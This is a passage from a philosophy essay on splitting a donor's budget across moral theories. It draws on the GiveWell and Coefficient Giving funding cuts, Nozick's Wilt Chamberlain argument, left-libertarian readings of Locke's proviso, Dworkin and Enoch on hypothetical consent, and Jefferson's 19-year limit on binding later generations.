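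GiveWell was a partner of this kind. In 2021, Coefficient Giving tentatively planned to give it $500 million a year, but said it could revise the figure if its assets, its standards or its other opportunities changed materially. All three did, and GiveWell got $350 million for 2022 and then $300 million in total for the next three years. The foundation wrote that GiveWell had been spending carefully because it anticipated a decrease, and that the two organisations had discussed the plans as they developed. GiveWell (2023) said the new sum was roughly what it had projected, though it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference. GiveWell seems to have been entitled to honesty and fair notice, and to have received both. It would have had a stronger complaint, like that of the malaria clinic with its newly hired nurses, if the foundation had promised the $500 million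 without conditions.

Expectations can also be low. GiveWell did not expect the foundation's support to continue past 2025, so it would have had little reason to complain if the funding had ended then. The renewal for 2026 did not give GiveWell a claim to later years either, because the foundation said openly that it had made no legally binding commitment beyond that year.

Some people now have claims that determine how a whole budget must be spent. When Coefficient Giving (2025) took its new name, it turned its former programme areas into funds that other donors can support. Twelve partners had already committed more than $125 million to a joint fund against lead poisoning. If the foundation lost confidence in global health next year, it could reduce its own contribution, but spending the partners' money on AI safety would wrong them. The lead fund would be protected from the foundation's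 change of mind for the same reason that Ruth's 60 units are protected from Omar's.

### Whether anything is left over

Imagine that a foundation spends $40 million a year on farm animals and comes to think $10 million would be right. Next year it will owe $12 million on signed awards and $1 million to staff who will leave. Several charities also had good reason to expect renewal, and $7 million would let them finish their projects and look for other funders. Spending $20 million next year and $10 million a year after that would meet all these claims. Open Philanthropy's 2018 policy of "smoothing" large cuts might lead the foundation to spend $30 million, then $20 million, then $10 million, which would cost $20 million more in total.

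The foundation doesn't owe the extra $20 million to the animal-inclusive worldview, though it may have other good reasons to spend it. Suppose another funder offers to take over every grant on the same terms, and all the staff happily move there at the same pay. The foundation could then cut its animal budget to $10 million, or to nothing, and no one would have grounds for complaint, even though the worldview's share of its spending had fallen sharply. If no such funder appears, the cut will leave hens in cages that they would otherwise have left. This may be a terrible loss, and the foundation should weigh it against what the money could do elsewhere. But it would have had to weigh the same loss if it had never had a budget for animals.

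People's reliance on funding can by itself justify cutting it slowly, but only for as long as they need to adjust. This holds whatever the reason for the cut, so GiveWell's partners needed as much notice of a cut caused by a stock market fall as they would have needed of one caused by a new moral argument.

Stability is another reason for the foundation to wait. If its credence in a worldview drops from 0.4 to 0.3 and recovers within a year, ignoring the dip lets it avoid dismissing staff and then hiring again. Once the credence has stayed at 0.3 for several years, this reason mostly no longer applies.

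Expertise is another reason for delay. The specialists who run a programme know far more about its grants than their colleagues do, and Open Philanthropy found that a steady budget let them plan and choose grants without comparing each one with every other cause. Rebuilding a team after disbanding it would also be expensive. These are good reasons to let specialists choose the grants, and perhaps to keep a small team in a field the foundation no longer favours, but they are weaker reasons to let specialists set the size of their own budget, because people tend to overrate the work they know. Coefficient Giving suspects it has a mild bias of this kind, and says it corrects for this by being slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations suggest.

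Together, these reasons can justify moving money slowly for several years, but they protect sums of money more than shares. A charity with a signed award of $2 million has a claim to $2 million, even if the foundation's budget doubles and the award falls from 2 percent of the budget to 1 percent. Nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving had a larger budget in 2026 than the year before. In a year like that, a foundation could halve a worldview's share without cutting any grants.

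## Nozick's basketball player: shares fixed by history or by a pattern

A charity with a signed award has a claim on a foundation's budget because of a past event, and Nozick based his theory of property on history of this kind. Nozick (1974), in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argues that people's holdings are just if they came about in the right way, however unequal they are. He contrasts this view with rules that require holdings to match some feature, such as need or merit, and argues that nobody could enforce such a rule without constantly interfering in people's lives. Proportional hedging also requires holdings to match a feature, credence. If Nozick's argument works against all such rules, a proportional hedger should worry about it too.

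### Acquisition, transfer and rectification

Nozick's theory has three principles. *Justice in acquisition* concerns how someone can come to own a thing that nobody owns. *Justice in transfer* concerns how an owner can pass a thing to someone else, for example by gift or sale but not by fraud. *Rectification* concerns what to do when somebody has broken either of the other two principles. If nobody had ever broken them, people would be entitled only to what they had justly acquired or received in a just transfer from someone entitled to it.

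Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in logic, which never lead from truth to falsehood. But he points out a limit to the comparison. A statement is true if somebody *could* validly deduce it from true premises, even if nobody has, while justice in holdings depends on what people actually did. A thief isn't entitled to his victims' money just because they could have given it to him.

Nozick only outlines his three principles, so awkward cases arise. In one of Cohen's examples, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where a neighbour mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin surely still belongs to its first owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* replies that Nozick can agree, because a just transfer requires more than the absence of wrongdoing. Ruth's title to her 60 units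 doesn't raise this problem, because her agreement with Omar was explicit.

### End states and patterns

An *end-state principle* judges a distribution only by who has how much. The encyclopedia entry gives an example in which three people's incomes could be (A) 12, 10 and 9, (B) 4, 22 and 13, or (C) 20, 8 and 8. A utilitarian who cares about total income would choose B, and an egalitarian would choose A. But suppose that in B the first person is a slave, the second owns him and the third is the overseer. In A the first person works in slave-like conditions for one week a month, and he is free only in C. Someone who chose by income alone would miss these differences, which matter most.

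A principle can take the past into account and still be an end-state principle in Nozick's sense. A principle that gives people more now because they had less before depends on how much people had at several times instead of one, but still not on how they acquired it.

A *patterned principle* requires holdings to vary with some "natural dimension", such as moral merit, need, or a weighted mixture of the two. Some patterned principles are historical, such as distribution by merit, which depends on what people have done. Others are not. Nozick's example is distributing wealth by IQ, which requires only each person's score and no information about their past. His own theory has no pattern, because people get what they have in many different ways, such as earning wages, winning bets, inheriting houses or finding things.

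### A million spectators

Nozick asks his readers to imagine that society has adopted their favourite distribution, perhaps equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. Spectators happily drop this money into a box with his name on it. Over the season a million people come, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

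If the original distribution was just and everyone who paid did so freely, it is hard to see how the new distribution could be unjust. People who stayed at home have exactly what they had before. Nozick also asks what the spectators' shares were for, if they could not spend them on something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the philosopher Hillel Steiner's complaint that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created."

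Nozick concludes that people's free choices will upset any pattern. To preserve one, a government must either stop people from transferring things as they wish or keep taking from people what others chose to give them.

Nozick admits this may be slightly too strong, because very weak patterns might survive. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest principles that require redistribution only under certain conditions, which Chamberlain's season probably would not meet. For example, if the rule were that nobody may fall below subsistence, a million people could each pay Chamberlain a quarter without breaking it. Lecture notes from Pomona College object that most patterns would not stop anyone from paying to watch basketball. This seems right, but Nozick can reply that a government also interferes if it allows the game and then confiscates the proceeds.

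### Cohen and Nagel

The socialist philosopher Cohen (2009), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, argues against Nozick that the people who stayed at home are affected too. What a person can do with her money depends partly on how much other people have. If Chamberlain uses his $250,000 to buy the only arena in town, those who never saw him play may have to accept his terms. Cohen therefore thinks a pattern can protect liberty by preventing some people from gaining power over others. He also doubts that the spectators have agreed to the new distribution. They were willing to pay a quarter to watch a game, but they may never have considered what would happen if a million others did the same.

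Nozick briefly considers effects on third parties in a footnote and asks whether it would be any different if the buyer and the seller had independently used their holdings in the same way. The question is fair for one spectator's quarter but less convincing for the total, because a million people with a quarter each could not easily have bought the arena and shut it.

Cohen also questions Nozick's assumption that interference begins only when the government collects a tax. *Justice, freedom, and market transactions* (Cohen, 2009) opens with Robert Hale's remark that governments use coercion to protect property even from peaceful trespassers. If Chamberlain owns the arena, the police will remove a child who walks in to practise. That may be justified, but it restricts the child's liberty, so we can't decide between Chamberlain's title and the tax by appealing to liberty alone.

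Thomas Nagel made a more basic complaint in his 1975 review "Libertarianism Without Foundations", writing that Nozick "starts from the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights." Natural Rights Libertarian quotes the review in a blog post defending Nozick, *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*. According to the post, Nagel later came to think that Nozick's account of rights as side constraints was fundamentally important, but he still noted that modern liberals do not count an unlimited right to acquire and dispose of property among the inviolable ones. An article from the Mises Institute describes Nagel as denying that people have any property rights independent of society.

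The blog post asks why a right to mental autonomy should protect hateful speech but not decisions about one's own money. One answer is that voicing an opinion normally leaves everyone else free to voice theirs, while owning a field keeps everyone else off it. But this doesn't show that ownership is illegitimate. Nor does Ruth's case need the unlimited right that Nagel rejects. A much weaker right would be enough, provided it forbids Omar from taking her units merely because he has changed his mind about charities.

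### A tax that everyone expects

Perhaps a government can keep its pattern without constantly interfering. Suppose it announces before the season that it will take 70 percent of very large incomes and share the money equally among the spectators. Chamberlain then keeps $75,000 of his $250,000, and each spectator gets back 17.5 cents, so each has in effect paid 7.5 cents to see him.

There is a good defence of this tax against Steiner's complaint. Nobody ever gave Chamberlain an unconditional right to $250,000, so nobody has taken one back. Rawls replied to Nozick in much the same way, saying that taxes are in principle foreseeable and that people acquire their holdings knowing they will owe tax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on Nozick's behalf. People's tastes, skills and opportunities change unpredictably, so a government that wants to preserve its pattern will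 have to keep changing the rules, and some of the changes will upset expectations that the old rules created.

The rejoinder is strongest against a government that raises taxes on income already earned. If it raised the rate to 90 percent after the season and demanded another $50,000, Chamberlain could say that he had played on different terms. If it raised the rate only for the next season, he could decide whether to play, though he might fairly complain if he had trained for ten years under the old rate. A periodic tax can therefore avoid most of Nozick's objection if each new rate applies only to later income.

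But this tax no longer strictly enforces a pattern. Chamberlain is still $75,000 richer than he was under equal shares, and he is entitled to that sum because of what he did, what the spectators paid and what the law said at the time. To restore equality, the government would have to take almost everything he earned, and he would probably choose not to play. The tax combines history and pattern, as most real tax systems do.

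Nozick has two ways of resisting this compromise. First, he considers a "principle of transfer" that obliges anyone with more than the average income to hand over the excess, and says a suitable definition could rule such principles out. That would settle the matter by stipulation, which is the sort of move Nagel objected to. Second, he argues that taking five hours' wages from someone is like making him work five hours for another's purposes, and so makes others part-owners of him. If this argument is sound, a year's notice does not remove the objection. But the argument is persuasive only if the wage was entirely the worker's before tax, which defenders of the tax deny.

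### Taking what nobody owns

The Chamberlain example begins with shares that people already have, so Nozick also needs to explain how anything comes to have an owner. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. And if someone pours her tomato juice into the sea, she seems more likely to have lost the juice than to have gained the sea.

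Locke added the condition, now known as the *Lockean proviso*, that "enough, and as good" be left for others. On a strict reading, everybody else must still be able to acquire as much as before. Nozick shows that this could rule out permanent property altogether. Whoever takes the last free field leaves the next person with nothing to take, which violates the proviso. Since nobody may take the last field, whoever took the field before it also left the next person with none they could rightly take, and the same reasoning applies back to the first field.

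He therefore prefers a weaker reading, which allows a taking as long as it does not leave other people worse off overall, even though they can no longer freely use the thing. An owner who would make them worse off can satisfy the proviso by compensating them.

The proviso also limits titles after people have acquired them. If every water hole in a desert but one dries up, the owner of the remaining one may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though the drought was not his fault. Nozick thinks the owner's right always had this limit, so the emergency does not override it. Even on Nozick's theory, then, later events can reduce what an owner may do with his property.

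The main rival to this account is *left-libertarianism*, whose best-known defenders are Steiner, Peter Vallentyne and Michael Otsuka. They agree with Nozick that people fully own themselves, but they think natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way, as Vallentyne (2006) explains in *Libertarianism*. Kogelmann (2018) writes in *Enough and as Good* that the two camps disagree over how to interpret Locke's proviso, and that this is what divides them.

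Steiner thinks each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. People may hold different amounts of land, but those who hold more than their share of the value owe the difference to others. In an exchange published by Liberty Fund (2013), Vallentyne similarly suggests that someone who takes more than a fair share should pay the competitive value of the excess. Otsuka thinks the shares should give people equal opportunities for wellbeing, so someone who needs more resources to live equally well should receive more.

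### Six people in an empty valley

Suppose Ruth and Omar arrive in an empty valley with 120 equally good fields, and each fences off 60. On an open market, a field would rent for 3 sacks of grain a year. If nobody owned the fields, each person could gather wild food worth 10 sacks a year. Leila arrives ten years later, finds no free fields and works on Ruth's farm for 15 sacks a year. Later, three more people are born in the valley and grow up.

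| View | After Leila arrives | After the three others grow up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict proviso | Nobody permanently owns any field | Nobody permanently owns any field |
| Nozick's weaker proviso | Ruth and Omar keep 60 fields each and owe nothing | The same, if everyone else gets at least 10 sacks |
| Equal shares of value | Ruth and Omar keep their fields and each pay 60 sacks a year; Leila gets 120 | Ruth and Omar each pay 120 sacks; the other four get 60 each |

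On the last view, the 120 fields are worth 360 sacks a year. With three people, each is due 120 sacks, enough to rent 40 fields; with six, each is due 60 sacks. If an illness meant that Leila needed twice as much as Ruth or Omar to have equally good prospects, Otsuka's standard would give her 180 sacks and the other two 90 each.

Nozick's answer depends on what we compare Leila's situation with. Her 15 sacks are more than the 10 she could gather in a valley without owners. But if Ruth had kept her farm and Omar had left his 60 fields open, Leila might have gathered food on the open land, sold some of it to Ruth, and ended up with 20 sacks. By that comparison, Omar's fence leaves her 5 sacks worse off, and he would owe her those 5 sacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* point out that Nozick sometimes compares whole systems of property, although his theory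 is about particular acts. The choice of comparison matters a great deal to late arrivals, because people in almost any productive economy have more than they could gather in the wild.

People born later also raise a problem for equal shares. If 1,200 people will eventually live in the valley and each must permanently have an equal area, Ruth may fence only a tenth of a field, and most of the land will lie idle for centuries. Annual payments avoid this because each person receives a share of the rent while she is alive. Otsuka suggests instead that when people die they should leave resources at least as valuable as those they took, free for the next generation to claim. Another version of left-libertarianism treats the valley as jointly owned, so nobody may own a field without everyone's agreement. *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income* dismisses this version as implausible, and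 it would be especially awkward here because the unborn can't agree to anything.

So under equal shares, three births can double what Ruth owes for her land, but the amount doesn't change when people in the valley change their minds about global health charities. The births also don't give anyone a share of her labour, which left-libertarians regard as entirely her own. People's shares can vary with the size of the population without varying with anyone's credence in a moral theory.

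### Credence as a pattern

"To each theory according to its credence" is a patterned principle, and the closest of Nozick's examples is distribution by IQ. The donor divides her money among theories in proportion to her credence in each. She doesn't need to know what she believed last year, which theory received money first, or how she arrived at her credences. If two donors have the same credences today, the rule assigns the same shares to their theories, even if one donor has held her views since childhood and the other formed them this morning.

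She could use a rule that took more of her past into account, such as giving each theory a share equal to her average credence in it over ten years. After nine years at 0.6 and one at 0.3, health would receive 57 units. This rule is both patterned and historical, like distribution by merit, and it would limit the effect of passing moods. But if she were sure that her latest credence was better informed than the earlier ones, she would have no reason to let them outweigh it.

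Lloyd's replay rule depends on what the theory-agents would have agreed to if the donor had always had her present credences and evidence, although it also seems historical at first. In *Priorities*, the donor has to buy F in return for D even if she never bought any D. By Nozick's standard, a deal that nobody carried out cannot create an entitlement, just as a thief is not entitled to what his victims might have given him.

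### Resetting a theory's share

Trade can upset a distribution that matches a donor's credences, just as it upsets a patterned distribution among people. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.1 in each of ten theories and gives each theory-agent 10 units. Nine of the agents each pay the tenth 1 unit not to fund a dam that the nine consider harmful. The tenth agent now has 19 units, and each of the others has 9. The donor then resets each agent's share to 10.

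If the agents were people, the tenth would have lost 9 units she had earned by giving up her dam. But the donor worked out the exchange on paper, so nobody gave up a dam, and nobody loses freedom when the donor changes 19 to 10. The reset may give the donor worse advice, because agents who expect one have little reason to trade. The objection about savers rests on the same problem. The donor should avoid the reset if it makes the model less useful, but she would do so to make better decisions, whereas Nozick was concerned with the liberty of people whose holdings a government resets.

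The donor can also easily answer Nozick's two challenges to the egalitarian. He asked how injustice could enter a distribution that arose from just steps, but she doesn't think it is unjust for one agent to have 19 units, only that it is no longer the best way to spend her money. He also asked how people could have rights to their shares if they may not use them as they like, but she never gave the agents any rights.

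Nozick complains that the word "distribution" suggests somebody handing out slices of pie, when in a free society no person or group is entitled to control all the resources. But the donor is entitled to control all 100 units, so Nozick's theory supports her freedom to revise the shares. If Omar forced her to keep to her original 60/40 split, he would be stopping her from using her own money as she now thinks best, just as the egalitarian stops Chamberlain's spectators.

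She is free to reallocate only what she still owns. If she has already given 60 units to a malaria clinic and her credence then falls to 0.3, she could make her total giving match her credences only by taking 30 units back. The clinic now owns those units and could object to losing them, just as Chamberlain could object to a tax nobody had announced.

Past mistakes also test whether history matters to a theory's share. Suppose the donor has 100 units to give in each of two years and a credence of 0.6 in the health theory. In the first year, a clerical error sends health only 30 units instead of 60. If she wants her giving over both years to match her credences, health should receive 120 units in all, so she should give it 90 in the second year. But if her credence has since fallen to 0.15, health should receive only 30 in all. It already has 30, so she should give it nothing more, and she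 never makes up the shortfall. But if a clerk had moved 30 of Ruth's units by mistake, Ruth would be owed 30 units whatever anybody now thought of global health.

The donor can still use the past as evidence. If health charities received so much last year that they have already hired every available nurse, another unit will do less good there. If they spent the money badly, she may expect them to do so again. But these facts matter because they help her predict what the next unit will do, and she could give them the same weight if someone else had paid for last year's nurses.

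Nozick allows that the usual patterned principles might be appropriate for goods that appear from nowhere, like manna from heaven, because nobody has a prior claim to them. The donor's budget is always like this for moral theories, since no theory has earned or bought any of it. For people, goods can be like this only until they are first divided. If Ruth and Omar find 100 units of manna on their doorstep, they might sensibly split it 50/50, and a friend with another theory of fairness might suggest 70/30. Once they have divided it and Ruth has traded 20 of her units for Omar's bicycle, Omar cannot ask for a new division on the grounds that the manna fell from the sky.

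## Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts: consent and legitimacy

Ruth and Omar agreed on how to split their manna, so Omar cannot reopen the question. When people have made no agreement, it is common to appeal to the one they *would* have made. Rawls argues this way about whole societies, and every contract between Lloyd's theory-agents is hypothetical in the same sense. In 1973 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised an objection that anyone who argues this way has to answer.

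### A price that nobody offered

The people in Rawls's imaginary contract are self-interested and temporarily know nothing about their own talents, tastes and convictions, a situation he calls the *original position*. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin grants for the sake of argument that they would choose Rawls's principles. But he writes that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all," and asks why their choice should matter to people who have never made one like it.

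Suppose a woman does not know on Monday what her painting is worth, and would have sold it to a neighbour for $100 if he had asked. On Tuesday she discovers that it is valuable. She was lucky that he didn't ask, but she owes him nothing for that luck. He cannot get a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that she would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin distinguishes a person's *antecedent interest*, which depends on what she knows when she chooses, from her *actual interest*, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in my antecedent interest to sell my ticket on a long shot for twice what I paid. That doesn't entitle anyone to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win. People in the original position choose cautiously because they don't know whether they will turn out to be poor and untalented. Someone who knows she is talented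 may do better under less cautious principles.

A defender of Rawls could say that ignorance only stops people from rigging the principles in their own favour. Dworkin replies that if principles favouring the talented are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason without imagining a contract. If they are not obviously unfair, ignorance does more than prevent rigging, because it changes which principles it is in people's interest to choose. Rawls could accept the first point. He says that we in fact accept the conditions of the original position, or could come to accept them on reflection. The imaginary contract would then help people see what follows from reasons they already have, and those reasons would have to justify the principles.

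### What an actual yes changes

Now suppose that the neighbour does ask on Monday and the woman accepts. She now owes him the painting and he owes her $100, whereas neither would have owed the other anything if she had refused. When she learns on Tuesday what the painting is worth, she still has to hand it over. Dworkin thinks that a person's agreement remains a strong reason for holding her to a bargain even if she miscalculated her own interest. An actual agreement can therefore still bind someone who has changed her mind about it.

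A promise made at gunpoint creates no duty, and neither do some promises that rest on a serious mistake. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, gives the example of lending a car. If Ruth lends hers to Omar without knowing that he will change the radio station, her consent probably still holds. If she doesn't know that he has no driving licence, her consent is arguably void.

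Hypothetical consent cannot do these things, because consenting is the use of a power, and a power has effects only when someone uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares appealing to hypothetical consent to giving a medal to someone who would have won under other conditions, or telling a thirsty person that there could have been water.

### Agreement as evidence of fairness

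Dworkin does find a use for imagined agreements. Two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player points out that, before the game, the second would have accepted a rule that hands are thrown in when the deck is short. Dworkin thinks this is a way of saying that the rule is so fair and sensible that only someone with a winning hand could object. If the second player can answer that argument, he doesn't need a separate answer to the claim that he would have agreed. And if he would have agreed only because he was desperate to play, his agreement would not even have been evidence that the rule was fair.

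Enoch sets out the general worry as follows.

1. An act is permissible because the person affected would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the act is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the act.

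Someone who accepts all five steps can still use hypothetical consent as evidence. A Christian may ask what Jesus would do without believing that an act is right *because* Jesus would do it. Likewise, Ruth and Omar might ask which rules for dividing their valley they would accept if they didn't know who would arrive first. They may then notice that a rule they had thought neutral favours early settlers. But other evidence can outweigh hypothetical consent, and a late arrival can object that Ruth and Omar have imagined the bargain badly. By contrast, a woman who has actually sold her painting for $100 cannot undo the sale by showing that the price was poor.

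### When nobody can ask her

Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a blood transfusion, but most people think they may give one to an unconscious patient who will die without it, because she would agree if she were awake. Dworkin accepts this. She was already disposed to accept the treatment when the doctor gave it, so she lost nothing by not being consulted. By contrast, the owner of the painting no longer wants to sell it on Wednesday.

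Enoch adds a second unconscious patient, who would gain just as much from the transfusion but rejects it because she is a committed Christian Scientist. He isn't sure that the doctor must let her die, but he is sure that treating her is more troubling than treating the first. A third patient would also refuse if he were awake, because needles terrify him. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him anyway. The man may regard his fear as a nuisance he would like to lose, whereas the second patient's faith is part of how she understands herself.

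These cases help Enoch resist the fifth step of the argument. A patient might accept a transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor does not need to know which, since any of these reasons would do. So the treatment may be permissible because she would accept it, whatever her reason. Enoch compares this to a biological explanation that cites a substance's solubility in water, when several different physical structures could have made it soluble.

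Enoch's account is less clear about a Christian Scientist who would have given in to temptation and asked for a blood transfusion if she had been awake. Her deep commitments count against the transfusion, but her hypothetical consent supports it. Enoch admits he does not know which matters more, and suspects both matter.

Enoch thinks actual consent protects both *non-alienation*, which a person has when her life fits the commitments she identifies with, and *sovereignty*, her right to the last word on certain matters. In his example, his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but she should pass the salt if he insists, because what goes on his food is up to him. Hypothetical consent can sometimes secure non-alienation but not sovereignty, because having the last word means that one's actual decision settles the matter.

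Suppose Ruth is in a coma, and a clinic she has supported for years will close on Friday unless it gets 10 of her units. Omar knows the password to her account. He has a reasonable case for paying if there is good evidence that she would want him to, and he should follow her values even where he thinks they are mistaken. But if she is awake and refuses, he may not pay, however sure he is that she would agree after a good night's sleep. In the original case, Omar moved Ruth's units to a cause she had come to favour, so her complaint was about sovereignty.

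### Refusals that should not count

Estlund describes the aftermath of a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says, and Joe refuses. Estlund uses the case to examine *authority*, the moral power to require people to do things by commanding them. On the view he calls consent theory, nobody has authority over a person who has not consented to it. If that is right, Joe escapes the attendant's authority by being callous, which Estlund finds implausible.

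Estlund points out that consent theorists treat consent as void unless it meets certain standards, but let every refusal stand, however bad the reasons for it. If void consent leaves people as though they had not agreed, perhaps a wrongful refusal can leave them as though they had. He calls this *normative consent*. It gives the attendant real authority over Joe, so he must sometimes obey her even when she is wrong. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water first, he should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high.

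Enoch thinks this kind of hypothetical consent is especially vulnerable to the five-step argument. It is wrong for Joe to refuse because passengers are injured and the attendant is trained, and these facts seem enough to put him under her authority without any appeal to consent. Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories, even when they include tacit, hypothetical and normative consent, do not have enough of the virtues of real consent to explain why citizens must obey the state.

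The idea is also hard to extend from commands to property. Estlund accepts that if you wrongly refuse to let someone touch you, that person normally still may not touch you. Ruth's units seem similar. Even if she acts badly by refusing, purely out of spite, to lend Omar 5 units for a week, he may not take them. Disputes over division raise a further problem. Almost everyone agrees that Joe should help the injured, but Leila may reject the division of the valley because she holds a different theory of justice. The others could then dismiss her refusal as wrongful only by assuming that their own theory is correct.

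### Hume's sleeping passenger

Few people have ever expressly agreed to be governed, so some political writers have said that people consent *tacitly* by staying in a country they could leave. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, asks whether a poor peasant or artisan is free to go when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compares this to saying that a man accepts a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, though someone carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume adds that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance from birth. He considers the truest case of tacit consent to be a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws.

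Leila is in the peasant's position. She works on Ruth's farm because Ruth and Omar had fenced every field before she came, so her staying is poor evidence that she accepts their fences.

Hume calls consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thinks it so rare that governments must also have some other foundation. James Madison was more reluctant to give up tacit consent. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 1790, he argues that majority rule must itself rest on an agreement, which everyone originally had to join. He adds that unless silence counts as assent, people who come of age later will not have to obey the majority, or else they must all vote again on every law. This argument shows that doing without tacit consent would be inconvenient, but it does not show that anyone has given it. It seems more honest to say that a majority may sometimes bind people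 who never agreed, and then to ask what gives it the right.

### Legitimacy

*Legitimacy* is the right to impose a decision on people who disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* reports that Rawls and some others apply the word mainly to the justified use of coercive power, while many philosophers apply it to justified authority. On the second view, a government may be effective because enough people go along with its commands, yet not be legitimate.

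A decision can be legitimate without being the best one. Suppose the correct theory of justice would give Ruth, Omar and Leila 40 fields each. If Omar hires guards and forces this division on the other two, the division is just, but he has no right to impose it. If all three elect a council and it gives Leila 35 fields, the decision may be slightly unjust but still legitimate.

Whoever imposes a division owes a justification to the people it binds because they have to live with its enforcement. If Leila plants wheat in Ruth's field, someone will remove her. She can judge for herself whether the boundaries are fair, but she has to plan her life around them either way. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012) quotes the philosopher Charles Larmore, who connects public justification with the respect that people owe one another where coercion is possible. Those who take this view furthest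 hold that every member of the public must have sufficient reason to endorse a coercive law.

That is a lot to ask, because people also disagree about which reasons are sufficient. If the council replies that Leila *would* accept its reasons if she were more reasonable, it is again relying on hypothetical consent, and on a matter where she wants a say. Enoch thinks it ludicrous to tell someone in a real political dispute that a policy forced on her leaves her liberty intact because her deeper commitments support it. A dictator whose policies suited everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictator. A more modest requirement is that the council hear Leila, give her its reasons, count her vote and leave her some way to get the decision changed. None of this amounts to her consent, but it gives her part of the control that consent would have.

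We owe this kind of justification to the people who have to live under the rules, not to the theories they believe. If the council taxes Leila to pay for climate work, it owes her a justification. Telling her that it had consulted its own moral uncertainty and given her favourite theory 40 percent of the weight would not be enough, because she would still have had no vote. A donor who spends only her own money does not have to give anyone a vote.

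### Contracts between parties who do not exist

The woman with the painting exists, although she made no contract on Monday. In Lloyd's model, neither the contracts nor the parties are real.

The painting example nevertheless helps explain a disagreement about these contracts. Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements hold the agents to deals they would have made before they knew the facts, which is like enforcing Monday's price on Wednesday. Lloyd's replay rule avoids this, but it too depends on a bargain that nobody made. If the agents were people, they could raise Dworkin's objection against both methods.

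Since they aren't, nobody can raise that objection against the donor. But Dworkin also points out that an imagined agreement at best draws attention to some independent reason, so the donor should be able to say what that reason is. In *Priorities* she can, because the plan the agents agree on is better on both of her theories than the plan without a trade. She could have seen this from the numbers without imagining any agents. Enoch's five steps don't undermine this use of the agreement, because the donor only wanted to find the underlying reasons. Where she can't find one, as when two ways of modelling the same bargain lead to different budgets, it would be a mistake to follow either budget just because the agents "agreed" to it.

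The donor also cannot defend the contracts as a way of respecting the values of agents who are unable to speak, the way a doctor respects the values of an unconscious patient. The only values at stake in the model are her own, the money is hers, and unlike the patient, she can ask herself whether she accepts the plan.

### The earth belongs to the living

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison to ask whether one generation has a right to bind another. In the letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he takes it to be self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. If a man's debts could bind his land for ever, he could use up its income for several generations, and the land would then belong to the dead.

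Jefferson calculated how long a society may bind itself. He reasoned that a majority's decision holds only while most of the adults who were alive when it was made are still living. He used a French mortality table to work out that half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that no nation could validly contract a debt that would take longer than this to repay. He imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest used up the entire rent of France. In his view, the living French would not have to hand their country to the Genoese, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors.

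He applied the same limit to constitutions and laws, calling a law enforced for more than 19 years "an act of force, and not of right". He did not accept that later people's power to repeal laws they dislike solves the problem, because repeal is much harder than it sounds. The people cannot easily assemble, factions capture their councils, and bribery and private interests get in the way. If laws lapsed automatically, people would not need to organise against a law to remove it, because it would continue only with fresh support.

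Hume had described the main difficulty some forty years earlier. People die and come of age every hour, so there is no moment at which a new generation can start afresh. Each generation could choose its own government if it replaced the last all at once, as silkworms and butterflies do. Jefferson's 19-year rule is a compromise that gives each generation a turn at deciding but falls well short of getting everyone's consent. A woman who turns 21 the year after a vote must live for 18 years under a law she had no part in making, and may then be outvoted.

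Madison objected that most property rights depend on laws. If those laws expired on a known date, land would lose value as the date approached, and those who wanted to renew the old titles would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones. He also thought that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. If the living enjoy improvements that the dead made, they also take on obligations.

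Suppose the valley's settlers borrow 400 sacks of grain to build a dam that protects 30 sacks' worth of crops every year. Leaving interest aside, they could repay 10 sacks a year for 40 years. Under Jefferson's limit they would have to repay about 21 sacks a year for 19 years, though people would benefit from the dam long afterwards. Madison's test is whether later people pay more than they receive, and those who pay 10 sacks for a benefit of 30 do not. This seems a good answer to Jefferson about the dam, but it is a weaker defence of permanent titles to the fields. Leila's grandchildren might be better off because Ruth's family drained the land, and still object that nobody has ever asked them who should own it. Such objections are realistic, since some actual settlements, including one in Alaska, issued shares only to people already born.

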